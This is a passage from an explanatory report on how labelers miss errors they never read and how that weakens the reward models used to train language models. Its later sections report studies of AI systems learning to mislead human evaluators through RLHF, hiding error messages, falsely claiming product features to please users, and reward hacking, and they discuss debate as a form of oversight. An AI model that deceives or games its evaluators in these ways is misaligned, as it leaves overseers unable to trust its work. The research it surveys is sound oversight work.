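A measure that predicts careful reading may stop doing so once labelers' pay depends on the measure. Suppose 70 of 100 labelers read the last paragraph of a response and 30 stop early. If 80 percent of those who read the paragraph notice an error in it, 56 labelers catch the error. The developer then announces that labelers must keep the last paragraph on the screen for 8 seconds to get paid. All 100 now do so, but only 10 of the 30 who used to stop early actually read it, while the other 20 wait for the time to pass. Based on the log of screen time, the developer would expect 80 labelers to catch the error, but only 64 do.

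The developer uses the planted error to learn about the other 16, so it's safer to keep at least one measure that doesn't affect pay and compare it regularly with the ones that do. If exposure rises but the hit rate stays the same, labelers are probably waiting instead of reading.

Labelers can also game planted errors. If the developer reuses the same errors, people will recognize them and may warn each other. Other labelers may report an error in every pair. A labeler who reports errors in 80 percent of the flawed recipes and 60 percent of the error-free versions is less useful than one whose rates are 60 and 5 percent, so the developer has to score both rates.

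### Consent, privacy and pay

Labelers should know what the software records before they agree to the work, even if they don't know which pairs contain planted errors. Webcam video needs the most care because a labeler can be identified by their face. Serrano-Carot and colleagues note that researchers need specific consent to store such video. Some trackers avoid storing it by analyzing the images in the labeler's browser and sending only the gaze positions. Cursor records are less sensitive, but de Langis and colleagues warn that they could also identify someone, and removed identifying information from theirs.

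Webcam measures can also be unfair. Belopolsky and Perdreau found larger errors for people who wore glasses and for people whose eyes were less open. If a developer cut the pay of labelers whose gaze seemed to leave the text, some would lose pay because they wear glasses. In *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), people who failed the accuracy check twice had to leave the study but were still paid, which is a sensible rule when the equipment is at fault.

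Developers should pay labelers more per pair when the method slows their reading. The PreferRead participants earned $3 for ten pairs of roughly 325 words each, counting the prompt. Someone reading clear text at 238 words a minute would earn about $13 an hour at that price. At the 325 milliseconds or so per word that labelers spent on the blurred text, the rate drops to about $10. Both rates exclude the tutorial and any time to think. To match the clear-text rate, the developer would have to pay around $3.90 for the ten pairs. de Langis and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment.

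Paying per pair also rewards labelers for stopping early. On clear text, a labeler who reads half of every pair earns about $26 an hour, twice as much as one who reads everything. Paying by the hour removes that reward, but then labelers can earn more by leaving the page open. The developer would still need planted errors to distinguish labelers who read slowly from those who are just waiting.

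## Getting the missed parts inspected

A developer can try to get more labelers to inspect an error, or try to help those who inspect it notice that it is wrong. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 labelers inspect the temperature and 60 percent of those notice the mistake, so 58 miss it. If all 100 inspected it, 40 would miss the mistake. If 70 inspected it but 80 percent of them noticed, 44 would miss it. With both improvements, 20 would. Most remedies improve one of these two rates, and a few lower the other.

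### Making sure someone reads the end

People who were told to search longer missed far fewer small targets in Lago's image stacks, so the simplest remedy for search misses is to ask labelers to keep looking. Making them wait is less promising. In *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) describe an experiment in which researchers gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. People slowed down but found no more targets, possibly because they had already decided and were only waiting to answer. A labeling tool that locks the submit button for 30 seconds could easily have the same result.

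Another approach is to show the material one piece at a time, so that nobody can stop early. Diaz and colleagues cut "Where's Waldo" pictures into 16 pieces and flashed each one in the middle of the screen for 150 milliseconds. The same 44 students also searched whole pictures for the same total time, 2.4 seconds. They found Waldo 65 percent of the time with the pieces and 50 percent with the whole pictures. They also reported him more often when he wasn't there, 17 percent of the time instead of 10, but the extra finds outweighed the extra false alarms.

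Most of the gain seems to have come from making fewer eye movements. In a later experiment, 38 students searched under four conditions. The total times in the last column follow from the timings Diaz and colleagues give.

| How the picture appeared | Waldo found | False alarms | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 52% | 9% | 2.4 s |
| In pieces, all in the middle of the screen | 70% | 14% | 2.4 s |
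| In pieces, each in its own place, without a pause | 48% | 25% | 2.4 s |
| In pieces, each in its own place, with a pause to move the eyes | 70% | 20% | About 9 s |

In the third condition, the pieces appeared from left to right and top to bottom, as in reading. Students had to follow them across the screen, and they did no better than with the whole picture and raised many more false alarms. Adding a pause before each piece brought their detection rate back up but made each search nearly four times as long.

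This gain probably won't carry over to prose. A person can check a small piece of a picture for a familiar figure in 150 milliseconds, but readers usually spend longer than that looking at one word. Readers also need to go back to correct misreadings and compare sentences, and a fixed pace prevents this. Peltier and Becker tried a slower version in which sections of a dimmed picture brightened in reading order, one about every half second, and stayed visible. People found Waldo 59 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when they searched normally. Peltier and Becker suspect that the display encouraged people to move on before they had finished a section.

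The extra false alarms would also matter more in labeling, because Waldo was in half the pictures and errors are rarer than that. If the rates from the first comparison held for 1,000 passages, 20 of which contained an error, reading in pieces would raise the number of errors found from 10 to 13, and the number of correct passages wrongly reported from about 103 to 162.

A researcher could test labelers by splitting responses into sections that open when clicked. The same format could keep labelers from skipping the end of a response in routine labeling. It would work as long as labelers set their own pace and earlier sections stay open for rereading.

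An overview might also help people decide where to look. In *A 2D synthesized image improves the 3D search for foveated visual systems*, Klein, Lago and colleagues gave people a single flat image that summarized a stack of scans. The image guided their eyes to suspicious places, so they overlooked fewer small targets by failing to look at them. The nearest equivalent for a recipe might be a list of every temperature, time and quantity in it, each linked to its sentence. The list would put "145°F" at the top of the page without software having to detect the error. Nobody appears to have tested this with labelers.

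When two responses are nearly the same, the software can mark the differences instead. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which radiologists compared a mammogram with an earlier one of the same patient. The radiologists were about 15 percent faster and slightly more accurate when they could flip between the two images in the same spot than when they saw them side by side. Marking the words that differ between two drafts of a recipe would similarly help a labeler notice 145 and 165 right away. This won't help with two independently written responses, where nearly every word differs.

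### Changing the order and dividing the work

Fregnan's reviewers found the discount mistake more often when its file came first, so another remedy is to vary what labelers read first. The steps of a recipe have to stay in order, but different labelers can start in different places. Suppose two labelers each read 70 percent of a response and notice 60 percent of the errors they read. If both start at the top, neither sees the last 30 percent, and together they find about 59 of every 100 evenly spread errors. If one of them reads the last 70 percent instead, they find about 70 with the same amount of reading.

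Starting a labeler partway through a response works only for finding errors. Someone who begins at step 7 of a recipe may not understand it well enough to say which response is better, so the developer would need a separate labeler, or a second pass, to compare the responses.

For very long responses, a developer could give each labeler only some of the sections. A person with 250 words to check is more likely to finish than one with 1,000. But if each section goes to a different labeler, nobody can notice a contradiction between step 2 and step 8. The developer could instead assign every pair of sections to a labeler. A response in four sections has six pairs, so six labelers would each read half of the response. That costs as much as three complete readings, and three people would check each section. The cost rises quickly with the number of sections, since ten sections make 45 pairs.

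### Helping people who have already looked

Once labelers reach the thermometer sentence, they need a reason to question the number. A checklist can give them one if it tells them what to test. "Look for factual errors" is too broad, but "compare each cooking temperature with a food-safety chart" lets a labeler who doesn't know the right number look it up.

Lists that only tell people where to look have a poor record. Viewing chest X-rays in a fixed order didn't help people find more nodules, and it led to more false alarms. According to Van De Luecht and Reed, readers trained to follow a fixed order correctly cleared 45 percent of normal images, compared with 60 percent for readers trained to look for suspicious regions. The first group looked at more places without knowing any better what to look for, so they had more chances to be wrong.

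Labelers could also judge each step separately before choosing a response. For each step of the recipe, they would answer "correct," "wrong" or "can't tell." The last answer separates people who checked the temperature from people who had no idea, and the developer can send the doubtful steps to a cook. Separate judgments also help with decision misses, because a labeler who thinks 145°F is too low but still finds Response A more helpful can record both opinions. But ten judgments take much longer than one click, and judging ten facts may lead labelers to give facts more weight in the final choice than they otherwise would.

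Practice with frequent errors might make labelers more willing to report what they see. Peltier and Becker note that only one of seven experiments on rare targets by Wolfe's group increased the share of targets people found. That experiment mixed in blocks of trials with many targets and told people after each trial whether they were right. False alarms also rose, so people seem to have become more willing to report a target without becoming better at telling targets from other things. A labeling team could run similar practice sessions with planted errors, but it would need someone to check the extra reports. Peltier and Becker had more success selecting people who are good at finding rare targets than changing the task.

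### What a second labeler adds

A second labeler helps most when the two miss errors for unrelated reasons. If each independently has a 58 percent chance of missing the temperature, both miss it 34 percent of the time. If both stop reading at the same place, the second also never looks at the temperature in the 30 percent of cases where the first doesn't, and both miss it 41 percent of the time.

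When few people know the right answer, how the developer combines the labels matters as much as how many people read the response. If 20 percent of labelers know the safe temperature for poultry and all of them read the sentence that gets it wrong, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five labelers notices. But anyone who notices will usually be outvoted. The developer should collect reports of errors separately from the choices and have someone check any response that even one labeler reports. If each labeler wrongly reports an error in 5 percent of correct responses, five labelers will send about 23 percent of the correct ones for checking, so this is practical only when checking is quick.

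The second labeler also shouldn't see the first one's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed mammograms after either a person or an AI system had read them. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. People may find it easier to overrule software than a colleague. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, 81 percent against 85, because the AI recalled too many healthy women for further tests.

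### Showing people their own gaze

An eye tracker could show labelers which parts of a response they had looked at, which ought to help because people remember poorly where they looked. Researchers have tried two kinds of gaze feedback, with very different results.

In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the places where they had looked for a long time. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) describes the method. After a radiologist searched a chest X-ray, the computer circled every area the radiologist had looked at for more than a second. The radiologist then looked again and could change the answer. Reports of real tumors rose by 20 percent and false reports fell by 27 percent, compared with a second look without circles. Van De Luecht and Reed's review lists only three readers for the study, so the exact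 figures are uncertain.

Later teams told people where they had not looked, or had hardly looked, and mostly found no benefit. Drew and Williams (2017, *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*) ran six experiments in which 109 people searched pictures for a faint colored shape. In some experiments, people could press a key to tint the areas they hadn't looked at. In another, a gray veil covered the picture and cleared wherever they looked. The veil made people slower. The aids didn't help people find more targets except in one experiment, where the share found rose from 71 to 80 percent, and that gain disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the test with more frequent targets.

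Peltier and Becker got less consistent results. People found Waldo 76 percent of the time when a gray veil cleared as they looked, up from 65 percent. When the veil instead covered each area after they left it, the rate fell from 66 to 53 percent. With this second veil, people also returned to far fewer areas and gave up about ten seconds sooner on pictures without Waldo. In a simpler search for a letter T among Ls, neither veil changed accuracy, but people took about 1.4 seconds longer to decide that there was no T when the veil cleared as they looked.

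The two kinds of feedback differ in how often they point to the target. Krupinski and colleagues report that radiologists had looked for a long time at about 65 percent of the tumors they missed. They had spent an average of 2.4 seconds on areas with missed tumors and half a second on areas without tumors. A circle drawn around long looks would therefore often land on a missed tumor. In the one successful experiment by Drew and Williams, people answered and then saw the ten areas, out of 24, that they had looked at least. If the target had been equally likely to be in any area, it would have been in one of those ten about 42 percent of the time. It was there in only about 8 percent of the trials that had a target, because people had usually looked near it already. (The 65 percent covers only missed tumors and the 8 percent covers all targets, so the comparison is rough.)

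Unlike the people in these experiments, labelers who stop halfway down a response may well miss an error because it is in the half they didn't read. A message such as "you have not opened steps 7 to 9" could help them, and the software could generate it from a scroll log alone.

Circling the places where a labeler looked for a long time is less promising for text. It worked in radiology because radiologists looked for a long time at tumors they failed to report. Students who missed a repeated "the" or a swapped pair of words looked at them no longer than at correct text. For errors like these, the computer would mostly circle long words and awkward sentences. Circling might still help a labeler who hesitated over "145°F" and then accepted it.

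### What a circle does to the rest of the page

Krupinski and colleagues describe a follow-up in which likely tumor sites were circled without using eye movements. Radiologists' performance improved by 21 percent, about as much as with gaze feedback. Much of the benefit evidently came from having a marked place to check, whether or not the mark reflected the radiologist's own hesitation.

In their own experiments, such a mark helped radiology residents detect very faint tumors. Residents who searched freely for 15 seconds scored 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.61 when two lines showed them where to look before the X-ray appeared for a fifth of a second, and 0.77 when a circle also stayed on the X-ray itself. Giving them two seconds instead of a fifth of a second hardly changed the results. With the circle, 15 percent of their fixations landed directly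 on the tumor, compared with 8 percent without it.

In an unmarked response, a labeler has to work out which of several hundred words might be wrong. If "145°F" is highlighted, the labeler only has to check whether that temperature is right.

The same circle made residents worse at finding tumors outside it. In the last experiment, some X-rays had a second tumor just beyond the circle, and residents knew to report tumors in both places. The circle raised detection inside it from 59 to 81 percent but lowered detection outside it from 35 to 18 percent. Only four residents took part, and they saw each image very briefly. But a labeler who has just checked a highlighted temperature might also miss an unmarked error in the next sentence.

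### Radiologists with AI prompts

AI systems now draw such marks on mammograms. In July 2025, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, reported an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists who each read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With its help, radiologists looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and at 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1. Their reading time was about the same. Their overall accuracy, on the same scale from chance to perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The share of cancers they reported rose from 82 to 87 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

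So the radiologists covered less and performed better, because the AI usually marked the right place. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Ten British screening readers read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71 percent of these cancers without the AI and 39 percent with it.

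*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib's team attributes this drop to reduced search effort. But readers' fixation rate fell by only about 6 percent, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second, while the share of these cancers they caught fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and took the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. If so, making them look at the whole image would not have prevented those misses.

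Incorrect marks on healthy tissue did less harm. Readers cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21 percent without the AI. But marks take time to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

Marks don't always make people look at less. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* that three radiologists reading chest X-rays looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs when the screen showed boxes around suspected nodules. They always read the images with boxes first, so they may have looked at more partly because the images were unfamiliar. All three knew that a fifth of the nodules would have no box, but they relied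 on the boxes to different degrees. One found 2 of 12 unboxed nodules in the session with boxes and 8 of the same 12 in the session without them, while the other two did slightly better with boxes.

The best evidence that AI can help outside the laboratory comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, while the usual reading by two radiologists detected 73.8 percent. Screening with AI therefore missed about a quarter fewer cancers, with the same rate of false alarms. The AI also decided which examinations needed one radiologist and which needed two, so we can't credit the whole gain to marks on the image.

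These results are compatible because the AI in the Swedish trial presumably missed a much smaller share of cancers than the AI in Taib's test, where the researchers chose cases so that it missed 14 of 40. An invented example shows the same tradeoff for text. Suppose a set of responses contains 100 errors, and unaided labelers find 40 percent of them. An AI system then marks 70 of the errors. Labelers confirm 80 percent of the marked errors but find only 22 percent of the other 30, the same proportional drop from the unaided rate as in Taib's study.

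| Errors | Total | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 70 | 28 | 56 |
| Not marked | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| **All** | 100 | 40 | 63 |

Labelers find many more errors when they can see the AI's marks. At these rates, the AI would help overall as long as it marked more than 31 percent of the errors. However, labelers find fewer of the errors that the AI missed, which are the ones the developer most needs people to find.

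### Reducing blind trust

People also follow wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80 to 20 percent.

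Asking people for their own opinion first seems to offer little protection against wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice in 36 percent of cases when they saw it at the start. When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 34 percent. Adding a heatmap of which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates roughly in half. Gommers's team is still testing whether to show AI information immediately or only on request, according to RSNA, a radiology society.

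A developer should still record the labeler's first choice before showing any marks. Even if this doesn't prevent mistakes, the developer can see what the labeler chose unaided and how often the AI's marks led the labeler to change a correct choice to a wrong one.

What people know about the system also matters. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which how computer marks were described and presented changed how heavily people relied on them. Before starting work, labelers could therefore be shown examples of errors that the AI missed.

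### Critiques of model text

For written responses, an AI system can explain a suspected error as well as mark where it is. A highlight on "145°F" helps only labelers who know or look up the right temperature. A critique explaining that poultry needs 165°F gives labelers the missing knowledge, so it can prevent misses that rereading would not. However, labelers then have to trust the second model's claim that the first model is wrong.

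OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published two early tests. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries of short texts. Those who could read a model's critiques found about 50 percent more. However, a labeler who finds more flaws may still choose the worse summary, because they can list three small problems and overlook the one that matters.

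In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique code, partly by having people insert bugs and describe them. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The raters had evidently missed many errors, though nobody recorded whether they had looked at the parts containing them.

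The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so in this case they mainly helped by rejecting false alarms rather than by finding bugs the critic had missed.

More recent work suggests giving labelers evidence to check against instead of a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people verify factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and conclusion, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. For the chicken recipe, this would mean showing the labeler a passage from a food-safety guide next to the thermometer sentence so they can compare the numbers.

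*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a fluent, confident explanation could make people trust a wrong suggestion more than a mark with no explanation would, but notes that the studies it found hadn't tested this directly. The effect of a critique on errors it doesn't mention needs a separate test. A researcher could plant two errors in a response, such as the wrong temperature and advice to rinse the chicken, and give half the labelers a critique that mentions only the temperature. If fewer of these labelers notice the bad advice than those without a critique, the critique has drawn attention away from it. An eye tracker would then show whether they had stopped reading after checking the temperature or had read the advice about rinsing and assumed the AI would have objected.

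## What unread errors do to reward models and to oversight

When few labelers look at an error, the reward model learns too small a penalty for it. Labelers tend to skip the ends of responses, so the penalty also depends on where the error is. A wrong temperature in the last sentence of a recipe can lower the recipe's reward less than half as much as the same error in the first sentence.

### A smaller penalty at the end

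In the usual reward model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the labelers' choice, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who choose the higher-scoring response. Suppose again that labelers compare the flawed chicken recipe with its clean twin, choosing the twin 50 percent of the time if they haven't noticed the wrong temperature and 90 percent if they have. If a share *s* of labelers look at the number, and 60 percent of those notice the mistake, then

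$$p = 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6 \times s$$

| Error | Look at it | Notice it | Choose the clean twin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 90% | 54% | 72% | 0.92 |
| Near the end | 40% | 24% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Anywhere, if everyone looks | 100% | 60% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Anywhere, if everyone notices | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

Good style can outweigh a penalty of 0.39. Suppose a friendly recipe beats a stiff one 62 percent of the time when both are correct, which makes the friendly tone worth 0.49. A friendly recipe with the wrong temperature near the start then scores 0.43 less than a stiff, correct one. If the wrong temperature is near the end, the friendly recipe scores 0.10 more, and further training makes the language model more likely to write it.

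The inspection rates in this example are invented, since PreferRead doesn't show how many labelers look at an error in either position.

### Why more labelers don't help

Random labeling mistakes are easier to deal with than unread errors. If labelers click the wrong button 10 percent of the time, a response that should win 90 percent of its comparisons wins 82 percent, and one that should win 60 percent wins 58 percent. The better response still wins more often than it loses, and more labels make that easier to detect. When labelers skip the end of a response, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the reduced penalty for errors there.

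Majority voting can make the result worse. Suppose Response A is better written than Response B but has the wrong temperature. Labelers who miss the error choose A 70 percent of the time, and those who notice it choose A 20 percent of the time. At the inspection rates in the table, 43 percent of labelers choose A if the error is near the start, so B usually wins the vote. If the error is near the end, 58 percent choose A. A majority of five labelers then picks A 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 95 percent of the time.

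The problem is worst near the ends of responses, where a second labeler tends to skip the same text as the first. Some datasets have only one label per pair, including the one from which de Langis and colleagues drew their pairs.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that which labels are wrong matters as well as how many. Wu trained reward models on public preference data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing the 30 percent of labels with the clearest winners changed a small model's preference on 23 percent of pairs. Reversing the 30 percent that were the closest calls changed it on 40 percent, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44 percent). These results are only loosely comparable to the effect of unread errors, because Wu reversed labels outright and chose them by how close the responses were, regardless of where any errors were.

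The usual quality check would probably not reveal the damage. Developers test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with labels kept out of training, and Wu found that reversing 10 percent of the training labels at random lowered this agreement by only 0.9 percentage points. Unread errors are also harder to catch because the people who labeled the test set skip the ends of responses too, so a reward model that ignores late errors may agree with their labels very well.

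### Learning about late errors from early ones

A reward model might still learn to penalize late errors by generalizing from the early ones that labelers noticed. This is most likely if the model can already recognize that 145°F is wrong for chicken, the training data contain many similar errors near the start of responses, and late errors are too rare for the model to learn that labelers overlook them.

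Generalizing in this way may only average the two penalties. If half of the errors are late and the reward model does not use position, it learns from an overall win rate of 66 percent, which gives every error a penalty of 0.65. That improves on the 0.39 that late errors would otherwise get, but it is too low for early ones. Some errors also rarely occur early. Recipes usually put the instructions for testing the meat near the end, and budgets put the total on the last line, so the reward model may have few early examples of these errors to learn from.

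Collecting more comparisons could make the problem worse, because a large dataset contains enough late errors for the reward model to learn that they have little effect on which response labelers prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people judge an AI system's work after seeing only part of it. In one example, an assistant installing software can hide its error messages. If the user takes the absence of messages as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what the person sees depends only on what the system did, even unlimited comparisons teach the system to maximize how good its work looks to that person.

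A labeler who stops halfway through a recipe also has to guess how good the rest is, and a good opening makes a favorable guess more likely. The proof doesn't apply exactly, because labelers decide for themselves where to stop, and different labelers stop in different places.

Lang and colleagues also show that a developer who knows what people saw, and what they believed about the rest, can sometimes recover the true reward. In the recipe example, the developer can take the amount by which the clean twin's win rate exceeds 50 percent and divide it by the share of labelers who looked at the error:

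$$\frac{0.716 - 0.5}{0.9} = \frac{0.596 - 0.5}{0.4} = 0.24$$

Whether the error comes early or late, the error-free version would win 74 percent of the time if every labeler looked at the error, so the corrected penalty is 1.05 in both positions. A log of what was on each labeler's screen could give a rough estimate of the share who looked at each position. The correction assumes that labelers who stopped early would have noticed the error as often as those who read on. It also magnifies chance variation, by two and a half times for the late error, and can't be used if nobody looked. It doesn't correct for labelers who looked at the number and saw nothing wrong.

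De Langis and colleagues suggest using reading records differently, to identify the words that labelers skip and filter them out as unimportant. That might remove filler, but it could also remove the sentence about the thermometer. Chang and colleagues trained language models on preferences predicted partly from gaze and cursor records, and response quality improved nearly three times as much as it did with an ordinary text-based reward model. Reading records are evidently useful for learning what people like, but they would help with unread errors only if the developer treated skipped text as unchecked.

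A developer can look for this problem without hiring anyone by putting the same error at the start, middle and end of a response and comparing the reward model's scores. If the penalty shrinks toward the end, the reward model has probably learned the labelers' habits, although it might also have trouble with late text for technical reasons.

### Approval without correctness

People can come to approve of a model's answers more often without the answers becoming more accurate. In the best-known demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both models were small by current standards. People then judged the answers and programs without knowing whether each came from before or after training.

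For the questions, 35 people each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, ten students each had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluation covered 250 questions in each task. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their output more often in every case. The last two columns show how often people approved of wrong output.

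| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong but approved, before | Wrong but approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the team instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward, rather than the additional training, therefore seem to have made the models more misleading.

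The experiment can't separate unread errors from errors that people read and believed, because the team didn't record where anyone looked. But many people probably never saw the sentence that would have exposed a wrong answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, and someone reading 238 words a minute gets through about 700 words in three minutes.

But some of these people clearly read false statements and believed them. One person accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The first reward in the table was also based on judgments from people with no time limit, yet it raised the share of wrong answers that people approved about as much as the second reward did. In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code, so the students relied more on tests than on understanding the program. They may have looked at the faulty line without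 understanding what it did.

Later experiments found a similar gap between approval and accuracy when people couldn't check the facts. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with help from a chatbot that knew product features they couldn't see. One version of the chatbot had learned from immediate reactions, and another from reactions after the outcome was known. Shoppers were about equally satisfied with the two at first, rating them 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But the first version's shoppers averaged −0.16 and the second's 0.43 on a scale from −1, for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, to 1, for buying the cheapest one that did. After learning what they had bought, 64 percent of the first group regretted it, compared with 23 percent of the second.

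*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of how often a chatbot said that a product had the feature a customer wanted. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, training for immediate satisfaction raised the rate from 21 to 85 percent. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 12 to 68 percent.

These were uncheckable errors rather than unread ones, and another language model standing in for customers supplied the training feedback. Nothing in a reward model's training data distinguishes an error labelers couldn't check from one they never reached, so the effect on training should be similar. Nobody has yet shown that a language model learns to put more errors in the places labelers skip.

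### When there is too much to read

As AI systems take on longer tasks, a person with a fixed amount of time can check a smaller share of the work. In ten minutes, someone reading 238 words a minute can read all of two 300-word responses, 24 percent of a 10,000-word report, or 2.4 percent of a 100,000-word log of an AI agent's actions. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check unaided. Random deep checks, decomposition and debate are three ways to use that limited time, and each relies on people differently.

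In random deep checks, a developer picks passages at random and has someone check them thoroughly, looking up every number. An error at the end of a report is then as likely to be caught as one at the start. If the checker covers 10 percent of a report and notices 60 percent of the errors there, each error has a 6 percent chance of being caught. The checker would catch at least one of 50 scattered errors about 95 percent of the time, so random checks are a good way to learn how error-prone a model is. They are a poor way to approve a particular report, because the checker would miss a single dangerous error 94 percent of the time.

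In training, larger penalties can make up for rare checks. A 6 percent chance of losing 17 points has about the same average loss as a certain loss of one point, although a model learns more slowly from rare penalties. How well larger penalties work depends on how well the checker recognizes errors. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a trained model can be misled just as their evaluators were.

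Decomposition breaks a large question into smaller ones that people can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theoretical paper, splits the checking of an argument into steps and treats human judgment as an "oracle" that the procedure can consult about any small question. But people make mistakes even on small questions. Someone who judges each of 100 steps correctly 98 percent of the time has only a 13 percent chance of judging them all correctly. The small questions also have to cover everything that could go wrong, including contradictions between distant steps.

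Debate has two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the aim as solving broad classes of problems with few questions to the human. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how few are enough. In one method, a debater called Alice writes out every step of a computation, and her opponent, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with *m* steps, the judge needs to read at most

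$$\log_2(m) + 3 \text{ bits}$$

For about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob is pointing to, one for Alice's result at that step, and two for the inputs she used.

The proof relies on Bob to find any error, so the judge doesn't have to. It also assumes that the judge can check a step perfectly, which is reasonable for simple logic. In the recipe, Bob could point to "145°F" and say that chicken needs 165°F, and Alice could insist that 145°F is safe. The judge would be looking at the right number but, without a food-safety guide, would have to decide whom to believe.

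### When judges know where to look

In recent experiments, directing human judges to a disagreement helped less than the theory might suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, people chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim, sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

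The gain from debate is probably real, but the group that read debates started below chance and had more room to improve. The two groups ended only about 9 points apart, which could be random variation with fewer than 100 people in each.

Even after the debate, 42 percent of judges chose the false claim. Lack of reading time is unlikely to be the main reason, because the whole debate took only about two and a half minutes to read. Carro and colleagues had limited each debater to three turns of 100 words to hold the judges' attention. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

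Debate didn't help people check factual claims in an experiment by Jain and colleagues. An AI assistant argued both that a claim was accurate and that it was inaccurate. People who saw these arguments did no better than people without help, whether or not the assistant's own verdict was correct. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments. Those who saw only search results and quotations improved from about 69 to 73 percent.

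Looking further can also make people more certain of a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with the model's help, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

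None of these experiments had a judge check one marked step in a long document, as Brown-Cohen's method requires. Their results suggest that the method would work best when the judge can settle the point independently, for example by looking it up. When the judge has to weigh one fluent argument against another, knowing which step to check leaves much of the problem unsolved.

Training could make the arguments harder to judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models through debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. However, the judge was an AI model, and the researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

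### Machines that read every word

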